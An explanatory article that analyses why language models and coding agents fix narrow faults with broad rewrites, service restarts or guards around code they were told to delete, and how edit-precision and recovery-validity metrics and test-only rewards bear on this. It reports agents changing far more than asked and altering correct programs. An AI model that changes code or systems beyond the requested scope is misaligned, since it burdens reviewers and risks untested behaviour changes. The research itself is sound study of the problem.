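# Why language models answer specific repair requests with broad, generic fixes

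## Narrow repairs, broad repairs and how they are measured

Programmers now widely use large language models to find and fix software faults. Some models answer a single request with corrected code, while others work as agents that run commands and edit files in a loop, with little or no human approval. Researchers have found that in both settings, models often respond to a request to fix one fault by rewriting a function, restarting a service or rebuilding an environment.

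A function that adds up a month's sales might have a loop that stops one day early, making the total too low. Fixing it only requires changing the line that sets the loop's bound. A model might instead return a new function that gives the right total but has new variable names, input checks and a different way of computing the sum. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a more extreme real case, in which GPT-5.4 responded to a one-line boundary error with 60 new lines.

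Something similar happens in operations, the work of keeping running systems healthy. An online shop consists of many small services that find one another by name, and DNS turns those names into network addresses. A faulty DNS rule stops the shopping-cart service from finding another service it depends on. The model restarts the cart service, but it looks up the same name, meets the same rule and fails again. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from incidents of this kind and does not accept a plain restart as an answer to a DNS fault.

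### Symptom, diagnosis, remedy and scope

Every repair involves four things, which are easy to run together.

| | Loop bound | DNS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom: what someone observes | The monthly total is too low | The cart service returns errors |
| Diagnosis: what is wrong, and where | The loop ends one step early | One rule stops a name from resolving |
| Remedy: the kind of action | Correct the bound (the model rewrote the function) | Repair the rule (the model restarted the service) |
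| Scope: how much the action touches | One line (the model changed most of the function) | One rule (the model interrupted the whole service) |

The habit concerns which remedy a model chooses and how broadly it applies it. A model can diagnose a fault correctly and still take the wrong action, so Qi and colleagues score diagnosis and action separately. They found many invalid actions after correct diagnoses, with DNS faults among the worst cases. A wrong diagnosis can also lead to a broad fix, since an operator who does not know what is broken has little to try except a restart. Evaluators therefore need to check the diagnosis before attributing a broad fix to the choice of remedy.

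A narrow repair removes the fault and leaves everything else as it was, while a broad repair changes much more than the fault. The rewritten sales function is a broad repair that works, but a reviewer has to read every changed line, and some of those lines may alter behavior that no test covers. Making a working fix that changes more code than the fault required is usually called over-editing.

The restart is a different kind of failure, a generic remedy applied without regard to the details of this fault. A generic remedy is a repair that people use for many different faults. Sometimes it is the right one. Qi and colleagues list a restart as the proper action when a pod (the unit in which Kubernetes runs a service) has failed, but they list raising the memory limit for memory pressure and rolling back the configuration for a faulty web route. Generic remedies can also be narrow. For example,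 a one-line check that skips empty values can prevent a crash without fixing the source of those values. Measuring the size of a repair will therefore miss some generic remedies, and testing whether the fault has gone will miss every broad repair that works.

### How a model learns to repair

Language models are first trained to predict text. This stage, called pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples, including vast numbers of existing programs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the result as a "base model" with a broad stock of information. If a base model is given a broken function and a heading such as "corrected version", it continues with whatever usually follows text like that, because it has no separate concept of a repair.

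Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers usually begin by training it on worked examples. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, gives the example of the request "Debug this code" paired with corrected code and an explanation. Next, developers tune the model on human preferences. People compare several answers to the same request, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Direct preference optimization uses less compute because it skips the second network and adjusts the model directly on the comparisons. With either method, the model learns what raters like in an answer, and raters may or may not care how many lines of code the answer changed.

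The remaining stage is reinforcement learning from tests. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), described learning from automatically checkable rewards as the major new training stage of 2025. For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the right answer. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, the coding agent makes tens to hundreds of tool calls, then receives 1.0 if all the tests pass and 0.0 otherwise. The one-line correction of the sales function and the full rewrite both receive 1.0 under this unit-test reward.

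The habit of making broad repairs is hard to attribute to a single training stage because the stages build on one another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source", because it reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reinforce those the model never makes. The book also notes that developers of reasoning and agent models often omit preference tuning. If broad repairs are common among a model's early attempts, a unit-test reward can strengthen them.

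### Measuring a repair to code

The pass rate, the oldest and simplest measure, is the share of attempted repairs after which all the tests pass. Papers often write it as Pass@1, meaning one attempt per problem. It doesn't distinguish narrow repairs from broad ones, since either kind counts if all the tests pass.

To measure how broad a repair is, an evaluator needs to know what the narrow repair would have been. Benchmark designers take a correct program, insert a fault, and keep the broken version only if it fails the tests, so that undoing the insertion is a known small repair. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) insert up to four separate faults in one program and then ask two questions about the model's answer.

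Recall is the share of the faults that the repair removes. For each fault *i*, the evaluator builds a hybrid program, with the known corrections for all the other faults and the model's own edit for this one, and runs the tests on it. Write $F_i = 1$ if the hybrid passes and $F_i = 0$ if it fails. With $k$ faults,

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} F_i .$$

Edit precision is the share of the changed lines that were necessary to remove the faults. If the known repair of fault *i* takes $n_i$ lines, and the model changed $L$ lines in all, the strict version is

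$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{k} F_i \, n_i .$$

Suppose a 20-line function has one faulty line, and a model fixes that line but also changes 11 others. The tests pass. Recall is 1 because the only fault was fixed, but strict precision is 1/12, or about 8%, because only one of the 12 changed lines needed to change. If the model had changed only the faulty line, the tests would still have passed and recall would still be 1, but precision would also be 1.

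Current models show this gap. On the held-out single-line faults in *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had a pass rate of 86.1% but an average edit precision of 61.5%.

Strict precision is a little too strict, because many faults have more than one sensible repair. One programmer corrects a condition in place, and another stores a value on a new line and tests that. Chai and colleagues wanted to discourage wholesale rewriting, and had no quarrel with a spare line or two, so they allow $\varepsilon$ extra lines per fault: two for single-line faults and one for longer ones. The $n_i$ in the formula gives way to

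$$\min(\text{lines the model's own fix needs},\; n_i + \varepsilon).$$

To find the first quantity, the evaluator tests runs of consecutive lines from the model's edit, from one line up to $n_i + \varepsilon$ lines, and takes the length of the shortest run that passes the tests. Extra lines earn credit only if the fix depends on them. In the worked example, precision stays at 1/12 if the one corrected line is enough, and rises to 3/12 if the fix also depends on two other lines. The limit on run length keeps precision from going higher, even if all twelve lines depend on one another.

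*QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds in tolerance another way. It divides the number of changed lines by the length of the faulty program, which gives 12/20 for the model's repair in the example and 1/20 for the smallest one. A repair counts as precise if it passes the tests and its ratio is at most 1, 1.5 or 2 times that of the smallest repair, depending on how lenient the evaluator is. The model's repair has a ratio twelve times that of the smallest, so it fails at every setting.

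Lines are a coarse unit, since changing one symbol and replacing a whole line both count as one. Excess edit distance, the measure that Zhu and colleagues use, works on tokens instead: keywords, names, operators and punctuation marks. Let $C$ be the faulty program, $G$ the program after the known smallest repair, and $M$ the program the model returned. The distance $d$ between two programs is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other, divided by the token count of the longer one. Then

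$$\text{excess edit distance} = d(M, C) - d(G, C).$$

An excess of zero means the model changed as much as the smallest repair does. Suppose the 20-line function has 160 tokens and the correct repair changes one of them. If the model's version has the same length but differs in 80 tokens, the excess is 80/160 − 1/160, or about 0.49.

These measures mostly track what programmers care about. Zhu and colleagues showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of passing repairs without saying which model wrote them. When a majority agreed on which repair was easier to review, they chose the one with the lower excess in 94.8% of cases. Zhu and colleagues also audited 100 repairs with a high excess. Of the cases they could decide, 82.3% contained unnecessary changes and the rest were valid alternative fixes, which is a fair argument for tolerating some excess. Edit precision agrees somewhat less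 closely with expert ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.72 in the study by Chai and colleagues.

Recall can fall below 1 even when every test passes, because a model may restructure a program so thoroughly that the evaluator cannot match its edits to the original faults. Zhan and colleagues avoid this in training by setting recall to 1 whenever the tests pass.

### Larger programs, correct programs and running systems

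The smallest possible repair is rarely known in real software projects, so Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, undo each block of an agent's change separately and rerun the tests. A block is necessary if the tests fail without it, and they call the share of necessary blocks necessity precision. Judging a repair by its size alone can be misleading. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real Python projects, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers had, but most of the surplus was new tests (61%) and documentation (13%). In program code alone, an average of 88.7% of the agents' blocks were necessary, against 86.4% for the developers. That small lead reverses under a stricter check that also probes behavior outside the tests, so it is safer to conclude that agents and developers are roughly equal on this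 measure.

These figures do not contradict the low precision found on small functions, partly because they count blocks of changed lines rather than individual lines. If the twelve changed lines in the worked example are adjacent, they form one block. Undoing that block brings the fault back, so necessity precision is 1, while strict edit precision is 1/12. Counting by blocks detects needless changes elsewhere in a project but can miss a needless rewrite around the fault itself.

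Sometimes the right repair is none. Bug reports go stale when someone else has already fixed the problem, and Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, test agents on 200 such reports. The no-edit rate is the share of these cases in which the agent leaves the code alone:

$$\text{no-edit rate} = \frac{\text{correct programs left unchanged}}{\text{correct programs given to the model}}.$$

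Changes to comments, documentation and tests do not count against the agent. Zhan and colleagues add a damage rate, the share of originally correct programs that fail their tests after the model has worked on them.

Counting lines is no use for a restart, which takes one short command. For running systems Qi and colleagues therefore ask whether the action fits the incident. Each of their 302 incidents comes with a set $A$ of permitted actions and targets, a set $P^{+}$ of plans that would repair the fault, and a set $P^{-}$ of tempting plans that would not. A model's plan $p$ is valid if it belongs to $A$ and to $P^{+}$ and not to $P^{-}$. Recovery validity is the share of incidents with a valid plan:

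$$\text{recovery validity} = \frac{\text{incidents with a valid plan}}{\text{all incidents}}.$$

A valid repair needs the right target as well as the right action. In the DNS example, repairing name resolution for the cart service is valid, but the same repair to the payment service would not be. Because $P^{+}$ is a set, the evaluator can accept several equivalent plans, much as the extra lines allow for several good repairs in code.

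### The explanations

Models' habit of making broad repairs has four competing explanations. Models learn from what people usually write, so common remedies may be their most probable output. Training may reward passing tests regardless of what else the repair changes. Models may treat a request for a repair as a request for more robust code. People may give vague instructions and wide permissions, leaving the limits of the job unstated. An opposing view is that a broad repair is often the right one, and that benchmarks therefore count some sound engineering as excess.

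## First explanation: common remedies are the most probable output

In forum answers, operators' manuals and commit messages, people recommend the same few remedies for very different software faults, such as restarting the service, reinstalling the package or adding a check for an empty value. The correct repair for one particular DNS rule follows hardly any fault descriptions. A base model learns to continue text as people usually continue it, so it should give common remedies considerable weight even before the details of the fault affect its prediction.

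Bayes' rule makes the argument precise. The weight of a remedy, given the logs, is its weight before anyone looks at the logs (the prior) multiplied by how well it fits them (the likelihood):

$$P(\text{remedy}\mid\text{logs}) \;\propto\; P(\text{remedy}) \times P(\text{logs}\mid\text{remedy}).$$

In an invented example, a shopping-cart service returns errors. From training, the model gives a restart a prior weight of 0.60 and a DNS repair 0.05. Other remedies share the rest and are ignored here. The log lines are eight times as likely under a DNS fault as under a fault that a restart would fix. Multiplying 0.05 by 8 raises the DNS repair's weight to 0.40, which is still below the restart's 0.60.

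| Evidence for DNS in the logs | Weight of restart | Weight of DNS repair | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.05 | Restart |
| 8 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Restart |
| 12 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Tie |
| 20 to 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | DNS repair |

The DNS repair becomes the more probable of the two once the evidence favors it by more than 12 to 1, the ratio of their priors. At 20 to 1, it has 62.5% of the combined weight.

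Favoring the common remedy can be rational. If 60% of such incidents really call for a restart and 5% for a DNS repair, a restart is the better bet, and a model with this bias will do well on faults that a restart cures. The bias becomes a problem when the training text misrepresents the faults. People may recommend a restart far more often than it works, because it is easy to describe and applies to any service.

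A model can also give good evidence too little weight. Suppose the log lines favour DNS by 20 to 1, but the model's training data included few incidents of this kind, so it in effect weighs those lines at only 8 to 1. It will choose the restart even though the logs were good enough to point to DNS. If this explanation is right, stock remedies will be most common on the systems and faults that a model has learned least well.

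### Tasks with one right answer

This explanation is hard to test on repairs because programmers disagree about the right fix. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used tasks with exactly one right answer, where how common the answer is should make no difference. The models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as of June 2023, are now outdated, but the experiments remain the clearest demonstration of the effect.

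One task was decoding shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. GPT-4 also did better on common ciphers. It scored 82% on a shift of one and 76% on a shift of three, the cipher Julius Caesar used, but 2% on a shift of two, which is no harder but which people rarely write about.

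A comparison of sorting tasks makes difficulty a less likely explanation. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32% accuracy, and mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common in web text. When sorting numbers, it scored 82% for ascending order and 80% for descending order, which are about equally common.

In the experiment closest to repair, McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each of a set of ordinary sentences and enciphered the result, so that "a bridge of their own" became "a bridge of their owl". Both models returned the ordinary sentence more often than the altered one. GPT-4 wrote "own" even though the input spelled out "owl" letter by letter. On a shift of ten, which it could barely decode, GPT-4 sometimes ignored the input and produced famous lines, including the start of Hamlet's soliloquy. This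 fits the prediction about poorly learned faults, that the prior has more influence on the output when a model has a weaker grasp of how input and output are related.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network's task has the form of multiplying priors by likelihoods, not that the network literally does this. They left the effects of later training stages for future work.

A year later McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. How common the task was mattered less than before. o1 scored about equally on most pairs of common and rare tasks, and a gap appeared only when the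 researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking it to sort words that all began with the letter *i*. It also used more reasoning tokens on improbable answers. Reasoning evidently makes a model respond more to the details of the input without eliminating its bias toward common answers.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, found the same kind of effect in smaller models. They gave three small Gemma and Llama models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random strings contain no evidence for any shift, so a model without a prior would rate all 26 equally, but each model clearly favoured some. The effect is less consistent in grammar. In *FreqBLiMP* (2026), seven base models' average accuracy on one set of passive sentences fell from 80.4% with common words to 65.8% with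 the rarest, but stayed at about 74% on sentences with causative verbs. Because the effect of rarity varies this much, its size for repairs has to be measured on repairs.

### How preference tuning can sharpen a habit

Pre-training supplies the prior, and preference tuning may then exaggerate it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, start from a finding in psychology that people like text which is familiar and easy to process. If the people who compare a model's answers share this taste, they will reward conventional answers for being conventional. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias. In simplified notation, they model the reward for an answer $y$ as

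$$R(y) = m(y) + \alpha \log p(y) + \text{noise}.$$

Here $m(y)$ is the answer's real merit and $p(y)$ is the probability the base model gives it. A positive $\alpha$ means that raters prefer the more typical of two equally good answers. To measure $\alpha$, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. From 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, they estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another's.

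Preference tuning raises the reward while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model close to the base model. The best solution to that trade-off is

$$q(y) \;\propto\; p(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{m(y)/\beta},$$

where $q(y)$ is the probability the tuned model gives the answer and $\gamma$ equals $1+\alpha/\beta$. Whenever $\alpha$ is positive, $\gamma$ exceeds 1, and raising probabilities to a power above 1 widens the gaps between them. Take the restart and the DNS repair at 8 to 1, with weights of 0.60 and 0.40, and suppose that raters see equal merit in both. If $\beta$ equals $\alpha$, then $\gamma$ is 2. Squaring gives 0.36 and 0.16, so the restart's share rises from 60% to 69%. With a penalty half as strong, $\gamma$ is 3 and the share is 77%.

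Sharpening amplifies whichever remedy is already most probable, which is not always a restart. When the evidence favors the DNS repair by 20 to 1, that repair has a probability of 62.5%, and squaring and renormalizing the probabilities raises it to about 74%. Preference tuning of this kind makes stock remedies more frequent where the evidence is weak or poorly understood, and should make them rarer where it is strong.

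The result also depends on the assumption that both answers have equal merit. A restart that leaves the DNS rule broken is a worse answer, and with $\gamma$ at 2 the DNS repair becomes more probable than the restart once its advantage in real merit exceeds about $0.81\beta$. But raters can reward that advantage only if they notice it, and they may not if they compare two plausible answers without running either. For code, answers often tie in merit, because a one-line correction and a full rewrite can both be correct. Ratings of general helpfulness cannot show whether raters find the rewrite more typical.

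Other work supports the idea that post-training narrows a model's output. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls where every option should have been equally likely. For some prompts, the favoured option was over a million times as probable as the alternative. The paper attributes this narrowing to post-training. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that answers can also be more varied than the target, depending on the model and the dataset.

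Less common answers also remain available after tuning. When asked to name a US state, models kept returning California and Texas. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked for several answers with a probability for each, the stated probabilities came close to the states' frequencies in a large sample of training text. Across creative writing tasks, this way of asking raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. A model that keeps proposing restarts may therefore still have the DNS repair as a lower-ranked answer.

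Where developers skip preference tuning, as they often do for reasoning and agent models, this route from raters' tastes to repairs is closed.

### Guards where code should go

The best evidence of a stock habit in code repair concerns deletion. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared patches from five models with the human developers' patches on SWE-bench Verified. In one case, the developer removed an obsolete assignment, while the model kept it and put it under an "else" so the program would skip it in the reported situation. Both patches passed the tests.

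In this pattern, which the researchers call Guard-and-Go, the model keeps the code that the developer removed and adds a condition or bypass around it. A language model classified the patches and had to cite lines from them to support each label. It found the pattern in 494 of 1,703 passing patches, or 29.0%. In the most common form, the guard handles the reported case and the old code still runs for every other input.

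A guard is a generic remedy but not always a broad one. Passing patches of this kind were larger than the developer's in 61.1% of cases, with a median size ratio of 1.67. The other 38.9% were the same size or smaller.

Failure to find the code explains only part of the pattern. On tasks that all five models solved, they edited the right file for over 92% of the lines that the developer deleted, but removed the exact line for only 44.6% to 51.6%. Keeping a line can be legitimate if the program works with it still there, so Ebrahimi and colleagues took 34 tasks where deletion was a large part of the human repair and added a check that fails if the targeted code remains. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, passed the original tests in 63.2% of attempts and the stricter version in 41.9%. Passing this check requires the developer's deletion, which may not always be necessary.

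The CanItDelete benchmark has 200 tasks from real projects, each of which gives the model a complete file and asks it only to delete code. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, succeeding on 79.0% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 74.0%, and the weakest of the twelve models reached 18.0%. In 69.8% of all failures, the model left in code it should have deleted. Explicitly telling five of the models to delete the code and not work around it changed their success rates by at most 2.5 percentage points. Giving them the exact lines to delete raised the rates by 6.5 to 31.5 points and, for four of the five, almost eliminated incomplete deletions.

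That last result resembles the bottom row of the DNS table, where strong enough evidence overcomes the prior. Ebrahimi and colleagues interpret it a little differently, as a sign that models lack knowledge of where a deletion should end. They propose several causes for the habit as a whole. People tend to solve problems by adding things, English text has the same skew, and models learn from that text. Coding agents also tend to act when they should leave code alone. The guard then passes the tests, so nothing in later training corrects it. They present this account as plausible and hypothesize that code post-training reinforces deletion too little.

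One test of the hypothesis used a single model with 7 billion parameters, trained twice with the same recipe. The second run added 12,821 examples of deletion, about 0.7% of the training tokens. Incomplete deletions on CanItDelete fell from 80.4% to 66.5% of tasks, and success rose from 6.5% to 13.7%. Success rose only about half as much as incomplete deletions fell, because in the remaining cases the model removed the target but damaged something else, mostly by deleting too much.

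This is direct evidence that the mix of training examples affects which repair a model makes, but it only partly supports the frequency argument. The experiment changed the post-training examples, so it doesn't show that the abundance of guards in ordinary code caused the original habit. Worked examples of deletion may also have taught the model a skill, besides making deletions more probable.

### From counts in training data to choices of repair

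A full test of this explanation would count how often each remedy appears in a model's training text and compare those counts with the repairs the model produces. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) come fairly close in *Model See, Model Do?*. They checked whether the buggy or fixed code for 16,899 single-statement bugs from Java projects appeared in The Stack v2, a public collection of source code used to train several open models. The collection contained neither version for 67% of the bugs, only the fix for 14%, only the buggy code for 7%, and both for 13%.

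The researchers then gave models the code that came before each faulty statement and let them continue it five times. The models wrote the bug more often than the fix in every group, though fixes should have been more common if models simply reproduced what they had seen most. Models that had seen only the bug reproduced it most often, while having seen only the fix helped very little.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that programmers' mistakes look natural because they resemble slips and idioms found throughout the training data. That data may contain a particular fix but far more examples of the general pattern behind the bug. On faults involving operators such as "not" or "minus", one model assigned the buggy version a higher probability in 18 of 23 cases, even though its training data contained only the fix. If this explanation is right, frequency still matters, but it is the frequency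 of broad patterns, which are much harder to count than exact copies.

However, the same models scored the fix higher than the bug in 77% to 79% of cases where they had seen only the bug, when the score was the probability of each version's least probable token. A model can therefore score the right code higher on one measure and still generate the wrong code.

The models in the study completed unfinished code. They received no fault report and chose no remedy, so it is only an inference that models prefer restarts, rewrites or guards because these are common in training text. Researchers have traced stock output closer to its source in fiction. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) recounts how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's recurring lighthouse story, with its hero Elias, to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Those stories were a fairly small set of examples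 from a late stage of training, and a stock repair could have a similar source.

*World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (2026) tests video-prediction models with a design that would also suit repairs. The rare physical rule always gets 5% of the training samples, while the common rule gets one, four or sixteen times as many. The model is then given a short or a long clip and predicts what happens next. Replacing the physical rules with restarts and DNS repairs, and the clips with log lines, would let the same experiment directly measure the prior and the evidence in the DNS table.

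### Why similar data produce different models

Even if the inference is sound, models are trained on much the same public code and web pages, so frequency alone should give them similar habits, but their habits differ a great deal. When GLM-4.6 used a guard in a passing patch, the patch was larger than the developer's 97.8% of the time, compared with 33.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. On CanItDelete, most models failed chiefly by leaving code in place, but GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 usually failed by removing the target and then cutting or changing too much. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, incomplete deletions fell from 114 to 20, while invalid edits after a complete deletion rose from 14 to 32. The way people write about repairs is very unlikely to have changed enough between those two models to explain the shift.

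Size accounts for some of the variation. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, inserted new tasks at controlled frequencies into the pre-training text of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. In a simplified version that the researchers could analyse mathematically, a model with room for $N$ features keeps the $N$ with the highest utility,

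$$u = \pi\lambda,$$

where $\pi$ is how often a task appears and $\lambda$ is how much the feature contributes to that task. With the invented frequencies from the DNS example, a feature that helps only with DNS repairs would have to contribute twelve times as much as one that helps only with restarts to rank equally. A small model may drop it, and a large one has room for both. Two models can therefore read identical text and differ in whether they learn the rare repair at all.

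Model size doesn't always matter, though. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found almost no difference between versions of StarCoder2 with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. But that range is far narrower than the thousandfold range Huang and colleagues studied, and the models were tested on single-statement Java bugs, which are not a rare and complex task.

Someone defending the frequency argument can also question whether training mixtures are as alike as they look, since most companies do not publish their data. The three small models that Cheng and colleagues tested each had a different prior over the same 26 shifts. But this defence attributes the generic fixes to each company's selection of text and its post-training, rather than to what people usually write. Comparing the repairs of a base model with those of the assistant built from it would help to separate the effects of text selection and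 post-training, because both models share the same pre-training text.

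## Second explanation: training rewards a passed test, whatever was changed

Models trained on much the same public text can still go through different post-training. For code, post-training now often includes reinforcement learning that rewards passing unit tests. A narrow repair that passes the tests gets no more reward than a broad one that passes, so this training may leave over-editing in place or even increase it.

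### A one-line fix and a rewrite earn the same

A common method for this training is group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets an "advantage" that depends on how its reward compares with the rest of the group. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

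Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and larger advantages have more effect. Suppose a model makes six attempts to repair the sales function whose loop stops a day early.

| Attempts | Lines changed | Tests | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two one-line fixes | 1 | Pass | 1 | +0.71 |
| Two full rewrites | 12 | Pass | 1 | +0.71 |
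| One wrong fix | 1 | Fail | 0 | −1.41 |
| One unchanged program | 0 | Fail | 0 | −1.41 |

The mean reward is 4/6 and the standard deviation is about 0.47, so the one-line fixes and the rewrites get the same advantage. If all six attempts had passed, every reward would equal the mean, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the task, even if five of the six were needless rewrites. Many groups give no signal. When Zhan and colleagues sampled groups of six attempts from models that had not yet had this training, all six had the same test result in 43% to 46% of groups.

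Equal rewards for narrow and broad repairs explain why this training doesn't remove over-editing, but not why over-editing would grow. The reward itself can make edits larger only if broad repairs pass more often than narrow ones. For example, if half of a model's attempts are narrow and pass 40% of the time, and the other half are rewrites and pass 60% of the time, rewrites make up 60% of the attempts that training strengthens. Rewrites could pass more often when a model cannot find the fault but can write the whole function again from its description.

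At the start of training, the evidence points slightly the other way. Zhan and colleagues drew 16 attempts per task and found that smaller edits were a little more likely to pass, with an average correlation of 0.13 for a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.14 for one with 9 billion. This could change later in training, because easy tasks stop contributing once the model passes them on every attempt, and starting over may be more likely to succeed on the harder tasks that remain. That is conjecture, since the correlations were measured only before training.

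### The PreciseCoder audit

To see how the reward affects a model over time, Zhan and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, an open model, on programs with injected single-line faults. At first the average edit size rose and fell with the pass rate. After the pass rate began to level off, edits kept growing, from 3.94 to 8.28 lines on the training tasks. They also gave the model 200 correct programs at intervals during training. It left 30.8% of them unchanged at the start, but an average of only 20.5% over the last three checks. They concluded that unit-test-only rewards are "the root cause of both behaviors", meaning over-editing and finding faults in correct code.

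They then compared models of three sizes before and after this training, on 1,205 faulty programs and 1,512 correct ones that the models had not trained on.

| Measure, before → after | 4 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 36.5% → 55.1% | 41.2% → 63.9% | 72.9% → 76.3% |
| Edit precision | 35.8% → 30.0% | 43.9% → 41.7% | 49.8% → 43.2% |
| Mean lines changed | 15.3 → 13.8 | 13.7 → 11.9 | 7.4 → 7.9 |
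| No-edit rate | 30.6% → 19.3% | 36.6% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 26.9% |
| Damage rate | 19.3% → 17.8% | 18.7% → 11.4% | 15.5% → 12.6% |

Precision fell at all three sizes, as the explanation predicts, but the average edit got smaller in two of the three models and barely grew in the third. The growth on the training tasks is consistent with these results, because Zhan and colleagues measured it from partway through training, while the table compares the start with the end. The rise from 3.94 to 8.28 lines is therefore a poor summary of the effect of training as a whole.

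Average precision can fall even as the average edit gets shorter, because a few very large rewrites dominate the mean number of changed lines, while average precision depends heavily on the smallest edits. For example, two successful repairs might each need one line. If the model changes 1 line in the first and 29 in the second, the mean is 15 lines and the average precision is about 52%. If it changes 6 and 20, the mean falls to 13 lines and the average precision to about 11%. A model could therefore produce both trends by shortening its largest rewrites while adding unneeded lines to its small fixes.

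The drop in precision also understates the effect. A repair that leaves a fault in place earns no precision, so average precision should rise when a model fixes more faults. The 4-billion-parameter model's recall rose from 48.5% to 60.1%, yet its precision still fell. Dividing average precision by average recall gives a rough estimate of how precise the successful repairs were. By this estimate, precision fell from 74% to 50% in the smallest model, from 83% to 61% in the middle one and from 67% to 61% in the largest.

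After training, the models made needless edits to correct programs more often but broke fewer of them. The needless edits were partly due to the prompt, which described the code as buggy even when it was correct. But the prompt was the same before and after training, so it cannot explain the increase.

### The same reward in other experiments

Ke and colleagues found a similar pattern in older Qwen models. They measured how often a repair passed the tests without changing more lines than the smallest known repair. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this rate fell from 60.7% to 47.4% on Python after training for correctness alone, even though the pass rate rose from 86.3% to 89.8%. In Verilog, a language for describing circuits, the rate fell from 36.7% to 8.5% while the pass rate rose from 57.4% to 68.4%.

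Their 3-billion-parameter model also shifted toward larger edits on Python, even though its rate of smallest repairs stayed at about 34%. Its pass rate rose from 53.8% to 80.5%, and almost all of that gain came from larger edits, so the smallest repairs fell from 63% of all passing repairs to 43%.

The training also made some narrow repairs harder to obtain. Before it, the 7-billion-parameter model could produce at least one smallest repair in ten tries on an estimated 74.2% of the Python tasks, and afterward on only 49.1%. This fits the view that reinforcement learning reshapes what a model already does. The model already produced these narrow repairs before training, and training made many of them rare.

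The effect carried over to a language the training had not covered. After Ke and colleagues trained a model only on Python, its rate of smallest repairs on Verilog fell from 36.4% to 10.9%. Its pass rate also fell, from 57.1% to 48.8%, so the larger edits did not produce more working programs.

In one of their cases, a function was meant to round numbers ending in .5 away from zero, but its two rounding operations were the wrong way round. Swapping them takes two lines, but the model trained only for correctness replaced the whole function body. Its version rounded −14.5 to −14 instead of −15 and dropped the original handling of empty input.

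The third experiment is harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward for correctness alone, and its passing repairs had an average excess edit distance of 0.189. Their appendix lists 0.089 for the untrained model, but we cannot conclude that training doubled the excess, because the two figures come from different setups. The 0.089 comes from an experiment with exactly one fault in every program, while the main experiment trained on programs with up to ten faults and tested on programs with one or two.

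Other methods also scored lower in the one-fault experiment. A model fine-tuned on its own smallest passing repairs had an excess of 0.107 in the main experiment and 0.061 in the one-fault experiment. A model trained with an added penalty for large edits scored 0.050 and 0.024. If the untrained model's excess changed by similar factors, it would be about 0.16 to 0.19 in the main experiment, close to the figure for correctness-only training. This adjustment is rough because the fine-tuned models also had different training data in the two experiments, but it shows that the comparison provides little evidence that the reward increased over-editing.

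### Is the reward the root cause?

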